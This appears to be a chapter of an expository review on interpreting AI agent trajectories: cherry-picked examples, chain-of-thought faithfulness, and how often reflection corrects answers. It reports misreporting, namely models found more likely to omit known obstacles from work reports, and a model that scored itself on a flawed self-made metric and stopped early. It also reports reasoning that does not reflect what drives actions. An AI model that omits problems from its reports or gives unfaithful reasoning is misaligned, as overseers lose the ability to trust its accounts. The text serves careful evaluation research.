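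Authors can reduce much of this problem by running both models ten times on the task they print. If model A succeeds nine times and model B once, the figure illustrates a real difference on that task. But the authors chose the task, so the difference may not hold on others. A later section covers statistical tests for paired runs.

### Selection without intent to deceive

Strictly speaking, cherry-picking means knowingly printing the favourable cases and leaving out the rest. But the calculations above don't depend on motive, and researchers can select just as strongly while trying to be helpful.

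Authors want a figure that readers can follow, so they pick a clear run, which is often short, with one mistake and one repair. The ball-to-sofa run, for example, ends after eight actions. Few authors would replace it with a 50-step run that contains four half-finished repairs, although the longer run may be more typical of the long tasks on which planning matters most.

Looking only at successes causes a different error, because it leaves out how often the same behavior appears in failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 300 runs, and reflects in 54 of the successes (60%) and 126 of the 210 failures (also 60%). The success rate is then 30% with or without reflection. Someone who reads only the successes will find reflection in most of them and may conclude that it helps.

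Many researchers also stop searching once they have found an example, and then forget how many transcripts they read. If they read them in random order, that number helps estimate how common the behaviour is. A behaviour first found in the second transcript is probably common, while one first found in the fiftieth is probably rare, since a behaviour present in 10% of runs would be missing from the first 49 transcripts less than 1% of the time.

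### An empty idea that won 20 times out of 20

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates how much selecting cases can affect a comparison. The archive is a collection of data sets for testing programs that classify time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart traces. The paper includes an extract from an imaginary research report about a new method called FQT. The report uses real numbers to compare FQT with a standard method on 20 data sets, and FQT has the lower error rate on every one, by up to 6.8 percentage points.

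FQT, or "First Quarter Truncation", throws away the first quarter of every time series and applies the standard method to the rest. It reduced the error rate by at least one point on 19 of the 85 data sets then in the archive. On one medical data set, its accuracy was 23 points worse. The 20 data sets in the imaginary report are those 19 and one with a smaller improvement.

The imaginary authors argue that they used the same data and the same classifier for both methods, so any improvement must come from FQT. This is correct for each data set they report, but readers learn nothing about the 65 they left out. Similarly, a side-by-side figure can compare two agents fairly on the cases it shows and still misrepresent the models.

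Dau and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results, though they do not accuse anyone of deceit. From about 2006 to 2011, people who wanted access to the archive had to promise informally to test on all of it, and some then reported results for only part of it. Dau and colleagues accept subsets when researchers justify them. They approve of a team that used 17 data sets because its algorithm was slow and these were small, a reason unrelated to which algorithm performs best. They reject lack of space as an excuse, because a single scatter plot can show any number of results.

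Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, got a similar result with two respectable methods. They compared logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, on 66 data sets, and the trees did better on average. But when they reported only the five data sets most favourable to logistic regression, it was significantly better by a standard test (*p*-value about 0.0026). If the methods were really equal and the choice of data sets unbiased, an advantage at least this large would have a probability of about 1 in 400.

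Their theory includes the formula from the start of this section. If a new method offers no real improvement, each data set still has a probability α of showing a "significant" improvement by chance. A researcher who can choose which of *N* data sets to report will find at least one such result with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With the usual α of 5% and 66 data sets, that probability is 97%.

Requiring more examples does not solve the problem. Komiyama and Maehara proved that a researcher required to report many data sets can still produce a false improvement if allowed to leave out somewhat more than half. By the same logic, twenty chosen trajectories are not much safer than two. Comparing the chosen cases with a fresh random sample works much better. When Komiyama and Maehara compared the five chosen data sets with five drawn at random, they detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. Anyone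 with an agent's logs could do something similar by printing a few randomly drawn runs next to the chosen ones.

### What a single case can establish

For some purposes one case is enough, and searching hard for it is the right method. If someone doubts that an agent can ever recover from a failed command, one genuine recovery shows that it can, provided that chance is an unlikely explanation. Likewise, an operator who finds one run in which an agent deleted the wrong files does not need to know how often this happens before looking for the cause.

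One case can also refute a universal claim. In a Sokoban run printed in *Train An Imaginative Agent*, the model generated a plan and wrote that "this plan succeeds; all boxes reach their targets in 9 moves". The plan failed when the simulator ran it. This shows that the model's predictions about its own plans are sometimes wrong, but not how often.

Cases are especially good at exposing faults that a score would hide. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.5-27B had 12 hours to improve a program for combining several partial 3D scans of a scene. The model invented its own measure of quality, scored about 0.90 out of 1 on it and stopped after 12 minutes. But the measure compared the result with only one of the scans, so it could reward a program for leaving out surfaces that were visible only in the others.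 On the hidden test, the program scored 22 out of 100. A developer could not have learned from that score alone that the model had been misled by its own flawed measure, but could see this by reading the run.

Finally, cases suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Another Sokoban trace in *Train An Imaginative Agent* shows the model imagining one plan, judging that it will fail, and only then imagining another. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model to look for alternatives only when it needs them. The paper's counts support this idea. Before this training, the model had judged its first plan a failure 32% to 58% of the times it imagined a second, depending on the test set. After 100 training steps, it had done so every time.

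The researchers also ran the rejected first plans separately. At the end of training, at least 95% of these plans failed in each test set. Each set had only 22 to 37 comparisons, but these counts are much better evidence of a habit than the trace is.

### How three papers chose their examples

Some recent papers explain how they chose their cases, and their methods differ. The strictest rule comes from work on robot control without a language model. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) present a controller that plans by predicting the results of its actions. In one task, TwoRooms, it must move through a doorway to a target. For their TwoRooms examples, they took the first four trials on their list in which the start was at least 16 pixels from the goal, so that standing still could not count as success. They fixed this rule before looking at any of the runs, and it did not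 depend on the outcomes.

All four trials succeeded, as expected from a controller that succeeded in 100% of its TwoRooms tests. The rule also selected an episode that an author looking for a showcase would probably have left out. In that printed episode, the controller's internal model predicted that the agent would get stuck against the wall, but the real agent went through the doorway. The episode ended 15.5 pixels from the target, just inside the limit of 16.

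The paper's examples for PushT, a task in which the controller pushes a T-shaped block into position, are weaker evidence. All four are successes, and their goals come from the simulator, not from the test set used for the published success rates. Bansal and colleagues say this in the caption and warn that the examples are not a success rate.

Bansal and colleagues also stated a rule in advance for choosing which PushT score to report, but unlike their TwoRooms rule, it depended on the results and so still favored good ones. The abstract gives a success rate of 98% on PushT. According to the appendix, this comes from one of eleven test sets of 50 trials each. They had planned to report the first set on which the controller scored above 96% both when it replanned often and when it replanned rarely. No set met this condition, so they reported the best one. The average over all eleven, with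 frequent replanning, was 94.5%.

By following the same starting positions through four stages of reinforcement learning, *Train An Imaginative Agent* removes one common explanation for a contrast, that the model simply got an easier puzzle the second time. But the results on these four selected positions improve far more dramatically than those on the full test sets. Two versions of the model, one that compares whole plans and one that checks individual moves, supply two of the examples each:

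| Training steps | Printed positions solved | Comparing plans, all 400 puzzles | Checking moves, all 400 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 4 | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 2 of 4 | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| 150 | 4 of 4 | 38.5% | 45.8% |
| 200 | 4 of 4 | 41.0% | 50.3% |

The improvement is real, particularly for the version that checks moves, but the printed positions make a gradual rise look like a jump from total failure to total success. Such sequences can also arise by chance. Each test set has 100 positions, and a model whose success rate stayed at 38% throughout would, if its attempts were independent, fail once and then succeed three times on about three of them. The paper's table of overall results corrects the impression, and the appendix helps by also printing failures from all four of the paper's environments.

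Zou and colleagues are the most explicit about the limits of their examples. They trained a model on long records of command-line work, and they print three annotated cases: repairing a network gateway, running a simulated physics experiment and scheduling care staff. They chose these cases because the links between observations, decisions and later work were easy to trace, and they write that the cases do not estimate how often such patterns occur. They are right to say so, because runs selected for traceable links cannot show that such links are common.

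The same paper's comparison of the trained model with the original Qwen3.5-27B on four research tasks, including the 3D scans, calls for more caution. Each model had one run per task, and the trained model scored higher on all four. If the models were equally good, the trained model would have a one in 16 chance of winning all four, provided the results didn't influence which tasks were chosen. If someone had chosen the four from ten tasks after seeing the results, there would be an 83% chance that the trained model had at least four wins to choose from. Stronger evidence that the trained model is better comes from elsewhere in the paper. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, its average success rate over three runs was 60.7%, against 46.8% for the original.

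The four runs provide less certain evidence of stable differences in working habits. In one task, the models had to write programs that steer a warehouse robot with as few button presses as possible. The original model wrote a program that needed 286 presses on average, almost as good as the trained model's final 281, but then removed the part that made the program short and submitted a version that needed 466. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model is better at preserving its progress. That may be true, but most of the gap comes from a single bad revision late in one run, which might not have happened in another. There is better evidence that the original model tends to stop early, since it gave up within an hour and a half in three of the four tasks.

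### What to report with a printed run

Authors can give readers most of what they need in a few sentences. Beside each printed run, they should state:

- the pool of runs from which they chose it, including the number of attempts per task
- the rule they used to choose it, and whether they had seen the outcomes when they set the rule
- the number of runs they inspected
- the counterexamples they found, with at least one in print

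In an invented example, an agent attempts each of 300 tasks once, and the researchers read all 84 runs in which a command failed. The agent changed its plan in 50 of these runs and succeeded in 19 of those 50. The figure shows the success with the lowest task number, and the appendix shows the failure with the lowest task number. If the caption includes all this, readers can see that the agent succeeded in 38% of the runs where it changed its plan, which they could not learn from the printed run alone.

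## Whether the written reasoning determines the action

A fair sample of runs can show how often an agent writes that the ball must be somewhere else and then goes somewhere else, but not whether writing this caused the move. The agent might have gone to the same place after writing something different, or nothing at all. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determines the action. Tests of faithfulness have found that agents almost always do what they announce. In one careful experiment, the choice was usually settled long before the announcement, yet inserting a single sentence could still change it. These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the path from text to action.

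### Three links between text and action

Written reasoning can come apart from the action in three places. The agent with the dirty cup can illustrate each of them:

| Link | What an intact link means | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to conclusion | The stated decision follows from the stated reasons | The agent writes that dirty cups need washing and that this cup is dirty, then decides to shelve it |
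| Conclusion to action | The agent does what it said it would do | The agent decides to wash the cup, then issues the command to shelve it |
| Text to computation | The text helps to produce the action, or accurately describes what does | The agent would have shelved the cup whatever it had written |

Readers can often use the trajectory to check whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether the action matches the conclusion. The ball-to-sofa run failed the second check because the model wrote that it was going to the floor but gave the number for table 1. Readers can't check how the text relates to the computation that produced the action, because a model generates every word and command through a numerical calculation and the trajectory contains only the output. An agent could reason soundly, state its conclusion and take the matching action even if that action was certain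 before it wrote any of the reasoning.

Two papers from 2023 established the main ways of testing whether written reasoning determines what a model does, though they tested models that answer questions, not agents. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed a feature of the prompt that should not have affected the answer. In one version, they made (A) the correct option in every worked example. The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern that had influenced them.

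In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, paraphrased it or added a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer did not depend on that half. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, its answer may depend heavily on the written reasoning even though that reasoning omits a bias that shaped both. "Unfaithful" can therefore mean either that the reasoning left out a cause of the answer or that it had no effect on the answer, and a paper that uses the word should specify which.

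### Rules and decisions in poker

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used language models playing Texas Hold'em poker to measure the two links that a reader can check. At each turn an agent may fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet), raise, or check (pass when there is no bet to match). Poker is suitable because a computer can estimate a hand's equity, roughly its chance of winning, by repeatedly dealing the unseen cards at random. The agent's own estimate can then be compared with this independent one.

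The measured rate at which agents contradicted their stated decisions depended mostly on how the software identified those decisions. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the decision. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, contradicted its decisions 26.4% of the time. When the agent had to put its decision on a separate labelled line, the rate was 0.7%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the two rates were 22.0% and 1.8%.

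The phrase-searching program failed because people and models mention moves they do not intend to make. If a model wrote "I should raise here. Against a tighter player it would be best to call" and then raised, the program would record a decision to call and count the raise as a contradiction. It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses.

The confidence intervals imply that Haiku's two rates come from different sets of responses, with about 190 and about 1,900 decisions, so differences in the prompts may explain part of the drop. Still, most of the apparent unfaithfulness was probably due to a fault in the measurement. A low rate of contradiction is also fairly easy for the agent to achieve, because it only has to repeat in its command a word it wrote a line or so earlier.

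The link from reasoning to conclusion was weaker. To examine it, Wang required the agent to write four labelled lines before acting: its equity, its pot odds, the decision rule and the decision. Pot odds are the price of staying in, calculated as the amount to call divided by what the pot would hold after the call. Calling a bet of 10 when the pot holds 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. The prompt supplied the rule:

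- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call

In one printed decision, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. Under that rule, raising required an equity above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, and 0.42 is nearly twice that. Haiku nevertheless wrote "call", explaining that the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" did not justify a raise.

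The agent's calculation leads to a different move from the one it made. Someone reading quickly would probably miss this and credit the agent with having calculated its move, because the trace contains two numbers, a rule, a decision and a matching action. The remark about marginal strength does fit the call, but a model writes its output in order and the remark comes after the decision, so the written remark could not have influenced that decision. The remark could accurately describe the deciding factor, or it could be a justification that the model produced to fit the decision.

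Such cases were common for Haiku. Of its 1,928 complete responses, 731 disagreed with the action that the rule gave for the computer's equity estimate. Wang could classify 653 of these. Haiku had misjudged its equity by more than 0.15 in 37.8% of the 653, and another 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), as in the printed example, Haiku stated plausible numbers and the right rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them.

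All but one of the 218 misapplications were too cautious. An agent that was simply bad at comparing numbers should have made mistakes in both directions, so something else probably made it favour safer moves. With a prompt to apply the rule mechanically and leave out caveats about the hand, such misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. But the new prompt also said that the agent "MUST raise" above the threshold, so the fall cannot be attributed to the missing caveats alone.

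The rule was crude, and a good player might be right to ignore it at times. Ignoring it could make the call better poker, but the call would still not follow from the stated reasoning. The agent copied the rule because the prompt demanded it, much as the household model filled in its "reasoning_and_reflection" field, and copying a rule is weak evidence of an intention to use it. Not every model had this habit. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, misapplied the rule in only 8.4% of its classified errors.

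### When the choice of move settles

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's choice of action while it was still writing its reasoning. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small, freely downloadable OpenAI model. In a 9 × 9 text grid, it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it received the complete map and was told whether it held the key, then wrote its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. It saw no record of its earlier moves, so each decision depended only on what it was shown at that step, and a planning program could work out which moves were best.

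Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in 95 of the data set's 200 trajectories, which contain 1,276 of its 3,194 decisions. They did this at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart. At each point they added text that forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. They define action commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable move never changed. To check the method, they compared the forced answer at the last point with the move the agent went on to make, and the two always matched.

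In the median decision, the agent first mentioned a candidate move 30% of the way through its reasoning. The preferred move settled at 49%, and its probability rose above 0.8 for good at 65%. An explicit conclusion, if there was one, came later still. Okcu and colleagues found a clear concluding sentence in 753 decisions. In 752 of them (99.87%), the preference settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens, compared with a median reasoning length of 1,480 tokens.

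Much was still undecided when the agent began to write its reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The move settled before the reasoning ended, but this does not establish that the second half was for show, since a person solving an equation may also know the answer some lines before writing it down.

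The point of commitment can also be identified only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference still had about a 9% chance of switching at least once more.

After the agent committed to a move, words to do with checking became 3.7 times as frequent, relative to the length of the text. By definition, none of that checking changed the preferred move at any later test point, because the commitment point is identified in hindsight and would have been placed later if a check had overturned the choice. The result therefore does not show that checking is useless. It does mean that a phrase such as "let me double-check", followed by the same answer, often appears when the choice is no longer changing, and a reader cannot tell from the printed trace when this is the case.

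Some of the early settling was probably habit, since the model already leaned towards moving right when forced to answer before any reasoning. At that point, the move to the right had an average probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended with it, compared with 0.14 for the final move in decisions that ended in a move up or down. Moves to the right also settled earliest, at 39% of the reasoning, and downward moves latest, at 61%.

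Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the agent changes its mind because it notices that it had a fact wrong. For 46 decisions, they asked the model after each sentence of its reasoning whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes (2.1%) coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. The changes also didn't reliably improve the move, since 182 went from a poorer move to a best one and 161 went the other way.

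Six questions about the immediate surroundings cover what a reader would most naturally use to explain a turn away from a wall, but they cannot capture everything that might change a plan, such as a better view of the route beyond the door. An agent can have the relevant fact available and still act against it. In three decisions that the researchers picked out as failures, the model moved into a wall although it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

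### The belief-action gap

The paper is named after its measure of how well an action fits what the model apparently believes and wants. "Belief" here means an estimate of where the agent thinks it is and whether it has the key. The researchers obtain this estimate with probes, small programs trained to read such facts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They infer what the agent wants through inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the agent's moves to work out which positions it seems to favour.

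Let *q*(*s*) be the estimated probability that the agent places on situation *s*, and let *g*(*s*′) be the inferred value of the situation *s*′ that a move leads to. The expected value of move *a* is then

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *q*(*s*) · *g*(*s*′),

and the belief-action gap is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move that the agent made. If the gap is zero, the agent did the best it could by its own lights, even if its beliefs were wrong.

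Okcu and colleagues give a constructed example in which the agent is unsure which of nine squares it occupies. Moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. The agent moves right, so the gap is 1.48. If it could learn its exact position before choosing, it could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up. The measure keeps this 1.39 loss from not knowing its position separate, so that a poor choice is not mistaken for a lack of information.

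Across all 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before reasoning and 0.268 when the agent moved after reasoning. For positions that the probes had not seen in training, it fell from 0.316 to 0.199. However, the probes became worse at reading the agent's position after reasoning. On unseen positions, they identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The researchers conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with the available information without giving the model a clearer picture of its situation.

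The fall in the gap is weaker evidence than the timing results. The inferred values used for the "before" figure predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new situations, when random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The values for the "after" figure predicted 45.2%. An agent will seem to act against its own preferences if the estimate of those preferences is poor, so some of the improvement may come from a better estimate. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a gap of 0.2 may not mean the same in both. The map remains in the agent's context throughout, and the model may still be able to use it even when a probe can read less about the agent's position from the last few tokens.

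These figures do not show how much the content of the reasoning contributed. Writing more text also gives a model more computation before it answers, and that alone could explain the benefit.

### Transplanted reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning affects the model's move, or only the presence of reasoning text. They took the prompt from one decision, attached the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and forced the model to answer. They used 396 of these mismatched pairs, with the borrowed reasoning cut off about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through.

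At all three lengths, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the actual prompt. Adding an instruction to ignore the borrowed reasoning changed the forced answer in only 5.8% of cases and produced the intended move in only 1.0%.

The written reasoning therefore affects the action and can outweigh the map the model is given, but how it does so is less certain. Before commitment, about 68% of the agent's sentences describe the map. Since the layout was the same in every decision, borrowed reasoning would mainly have misinformed the model about where it was and whether it had the key. The model may have chosen a sensible move for the wrong square. If so, it relies on the text as notes, and may be taking its location from them rather than an argument for a particular move.

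A second experiment inserted just one sentence into the agent's own reasoning. The sentence began "Wait, I should double-check this" and went on to assert, after a supposed second look at the grid, that the model's second-favourite move was correct. It offered no reason. In the 201 cases where this move differed from the one the agent eventually made, the insertion usually changed the forced answer:

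| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the insertion | Answers that switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred answer in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mainly from what the sentence asserted. A printed reflection that sounds like self-correction can therefore redirect an agent even if it contains no new observation or argument. When an agent changes its action after writing "wait", the text may well have caused the change without the agent doing the re-examination the text describes.

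The experiment also shows that an early commitment can be reversed. Even when the eventual move already had a probability of at least 0.95, inserting one contrary sentence overturned it more often than not. A preference that stops changing in an undisturbed run may therefore be stable only because the later text happens to agree with it. However, the model had to answer immediately after the inserted sentence. If it had been able to continue, it might have looked at the map again and recovered. Experiments with planted errors test for this kind of recovery.

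The researchers had much less success when they tried to redirect the agent by editing its activations rather than using words. From the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But when they added a pattern associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. These failures apply only to the edits they tried, but they are a reason not to treat a successful probe as an explanation, since a quantity that can be read from a model's activations need not affect what the model does.

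All of this evidence comes from one small model on one map, in a task that gives the agent no history to reflect on. Agents that work for hours and receive test results and error messages along the way may choose their actions quite differently.

### Cutting a robot's reasoning short

Robots need a variation on the same test because their actions are movements of varying size rather than choices among four options. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with robot arms that write a fixed series of reasoning steps before each movement. The steps restate the task, give a plan, name the current subtask, choose a direction and list the visible objects. This reasoning, called embodied chain of thought, is slow. The original system took about five seconds per movement in simulation.

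The test, which they call action faithfulness, forces the robot to act after only the first *i* steps and compares this action, *A*ᵢ, with the action *A* that follows the complete reasoning. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two:

*AF*ᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁

Suppose the robot moves its hand 3 cm to the right and 1 cm down after completing its reasoning. If it has to act after writing only the plan, it moves 1 cm to the right and stays level. The two movements differ by 2 cm horizontally and 1 cm vertically, so the score at that point is 2 + 1 = 3. A high score means the remaining steps changed the action, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign of faithfulness. A score near zero means the robot would have done much the same without them.

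The score was notably low when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, meaning that its immediate action was already close to its final one. Duan and colleagues think this is probably because they built on a model that had originally learned to act without reasoning and kept that ability. A viewer who saw a plan, a subtask and a sensible movement appear in order would have no way of noticing that the robot would have chosen a similar action without the reasoning.

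A high score also calls for some caution, because it measures dependence, and a robot can depend on a wrong step, such as one that mislabels an object. Interrupted reasoning may also be unlike anything in the robot's training, so that the action changes because the input is unfamiliar rather than because essential information is missing.

The paper's main purpose was to make the robots faster, and its fastest version makes the traces even harder to interpret. In this version, the robot moves while the model is still generating new reasoning, so each movement relies on earlier text. Its faithfulness scores were generally lower than the original system's, yet it succeeded in 77.5% of simulated trials, against 70.3% for the original, and took about 0.7 seconds per movement. Good performance evidently does not require each action to depend closely on the reasoning printed beside it. A reader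 of such traces also has to find out which text was in the model's context when it acted, because the sentence next to a movement may have arrived too late to affect it.

### What a reader can still infer

If an agent states its decision in a fixed form just before acting, the statement will nearly always match the action. If the reasons are explicit enough, as in the poker example, a reader can also check whether the decision follows from them. A decision that doesn't follow shows that the stated reasons don't fully explain the choice. Even when the decision does follow, the stated reasons might be the real ones, or the action might equally have come from habit.

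Traces are more useful for explaining an agent's mistakes than for confirming its good judgement. Models tend to act on what is already written, so a false statement early in a run is a plausible cause of later mistakes. A possible example is the household agent in *Reflexion* that wrote as if it already held an object. A developer could correct that sentence, let the run continue and see whether the commands improve. Editing a correct diagnosis could similarly test whether it led to the success that followed, but papers that report such cases rarely include this test.

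Omissions in a trace, or in the summary an agent writes when it finishes, are especially hard to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that these two models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. An account that mentions no difficulties is therefore poor evidence that there were none, and the record of commands and error messages is better evidence.

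Reasoning traces give the weakest support to claims about timing. An agent's announcement of a new plan does not mark when it adopted the plan, and a check that confirms the plan may have had no chance of changing it. In the ball-to-sofa run, either the simulator's error message or the model's written diagnosis could have sent the robot to the table. If the robot went there just as often in reruns with only the diagnosis deleted, the diagnosis was unnecessary.

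## How often reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one

A sentence that begins with "wait" can change what a model does next, but the change may be for the worse. To find out whether reflection helps, researchers need to know whether the model's answer was right before and after it reflected. Most of the measurements come from mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check each answer. In these tests, reflection usually repeats the answer the model already had. It also corrects some wrong answers and replaces some right answers with wrong ones, but the measured rates of both depend heavily on the denominator researchers use.

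### Four transitions and three rates

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reflects on each answer and then gives a final one. Seventy of the first answers are right and 30 are wrong. Reflection repairs three of the wrong answers and spoils one of the right ones:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right (70) | 69 preserved | 1 spoiled |
| First answer wrong (30) | 3 repaired | 27 still wrong |

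The correction rate is the share of initially wrong cases that end right, here 3 out of 30, or 10%. The harm rate is the share of initially right cases that end wrong, here 1 out of 70, or 1.4%. The net gain is final accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, here 72% minus 70%, or 2 percentage points.

Papers often instead report the share of reflections that are corrective, which gives a much bleaker impression. If the model reflects four times on each of the 100 questions, only 3 of its 400 reflections (0.75%) turn a wrong answer into a right one. But even a model that repaired all 30 wrong answers would score only 7.5%, because most reflections happen when the answer is already right, and a wrong answer needs only one successful repair however often the model checks it. The share also falls if a model checks its right answers more often, even if it is no worse at repairing wrong ones.

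The net gain has a different weakness, because it depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is first-answer accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *h* the harm rate, then

net gain = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*.

Reflection therefore helps only if *c*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The correction rate has to be more than 2.3 times the harm rate for a model that initially gets 70% of answers right, and more than 19 times for one that gets 95% right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this threshold matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering, because they already get most questions right.

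Researchers should report both how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones, because a model that changes its mind easily may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested this in three small models that had to reply to a user's objection. The researchers trained a probe to separate wrong answers the model kept from those it corrected, then applied it to questions the model had answered correctly. When replies were cut short, the probe also predicted, somewhat better than chance, which right answers the model would abandon. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones therefore seem to share a cause, at least when the model has little room to think.

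Even when reflection spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones in individual runs, it does not always make the whole system worse. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method that revises many answers to the same question and takes the most common result. Scattered harmful changes lose the vote, but a correction that recurs across many runs can change the final answer.

### First and final answers in eight models

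For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models. They used five sets of mathematics problems, some fairly easy and some from difficult competitions. A language model marked every line in each response that stated a possible answer. Kang and colleagues call the text between two such lines a reflection. Their definition is broader than the one used here, because that text might contain a new solution without re-examining the old one.

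Four people checked a sample of 426 marked lines from 100 responses and judged about 94% of the marks correct. They saw only lines the model had marked, so the check does not show how many answers the model missed.

Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. Corrective reflections, which replaced a wrong answer with a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first answer to the final one. They conclude that reflection rarely corrects anything and that the first try largely determines the result.

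Their accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of the correction rate. Dividing the net gain by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a minimum, since the repairs must also have made up for any spoiled answers:

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Minimum correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
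| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |

Repairing between a fourteenth and a fifth of one's mistakes is modest, but it is a good deal more than "less than 2%" suggests.

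The correction rate also varies greatly with difficulty. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, Magistral-Small's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% between its first and final answers, so it corrected at least half of its wrong first answers. It stated an answer 9.3 times per response, which makes about 830 reflections per 100 responses, and three corrections are only about 0.4% of those. On the 2024 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.2%, so it corrected at least about 2% of its wrong first answers. This is probably because mistakes on easy problems are often slips that rechecking can catch, whereas a model that gets a hard problem wrong may not know how to solve it.

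The high figure for easy problems may be inflated. If the marking program counted an intermediate number as an answer, it would record a wrong first answer and a correction that never happened. Since 6% of the program's marks are in doubt and only 6% of Magistral-Small's first answers were marked wrong, such errors could account for many of the apparent corrections.

Kang and colleagues also tested the value of reflection by removing it. They trained a small program to recognize when Qwen3-8B had stated an answer, and stopped the reasoning there. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Accuracy fell more on the 2025 competition problems, from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of this loss may come from the program stopping the model too early, but the result suggests that the later reasoning improved accuracy somewhat.

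Models do not limit reflection to hard problems. Six of the eight models stated more answers per response on the easier MATH-500 than on either set of competition problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) likewise found that reflective steps were no more frequent on harder problems and often just rechecked intermediate results. Frequent reflection may therefore be a sign that the problem was easy.

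### Newer models on picture puzzles

Low correction rates also occur outside mathematics and in models newer than those from 2025. *AhaPro* (2026) tested models on Chinese rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for the words of an idiom. It defined the first answer as the first one that the model clearly preferred and then checked. In 172 runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent Google model, 99 first answers were wrong, and the model corrected three of them. The net gain was zero, so it must also have changed three of the 73 right answers to wrong ones. The three corrections exclude one case in which the model only replaced an idiom with a closely related form.

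Correction rates are hard to compare between models because a stronger model gets fewer first answers wrong, and those may be harder to repair. *AhaPro* therefore compared two Qwen models on the 68 puzzles that both had initially got wrong. One repaired 4 and the other 10. The difficulty of the puzzles cannot explain this difference, though the numbers are small.

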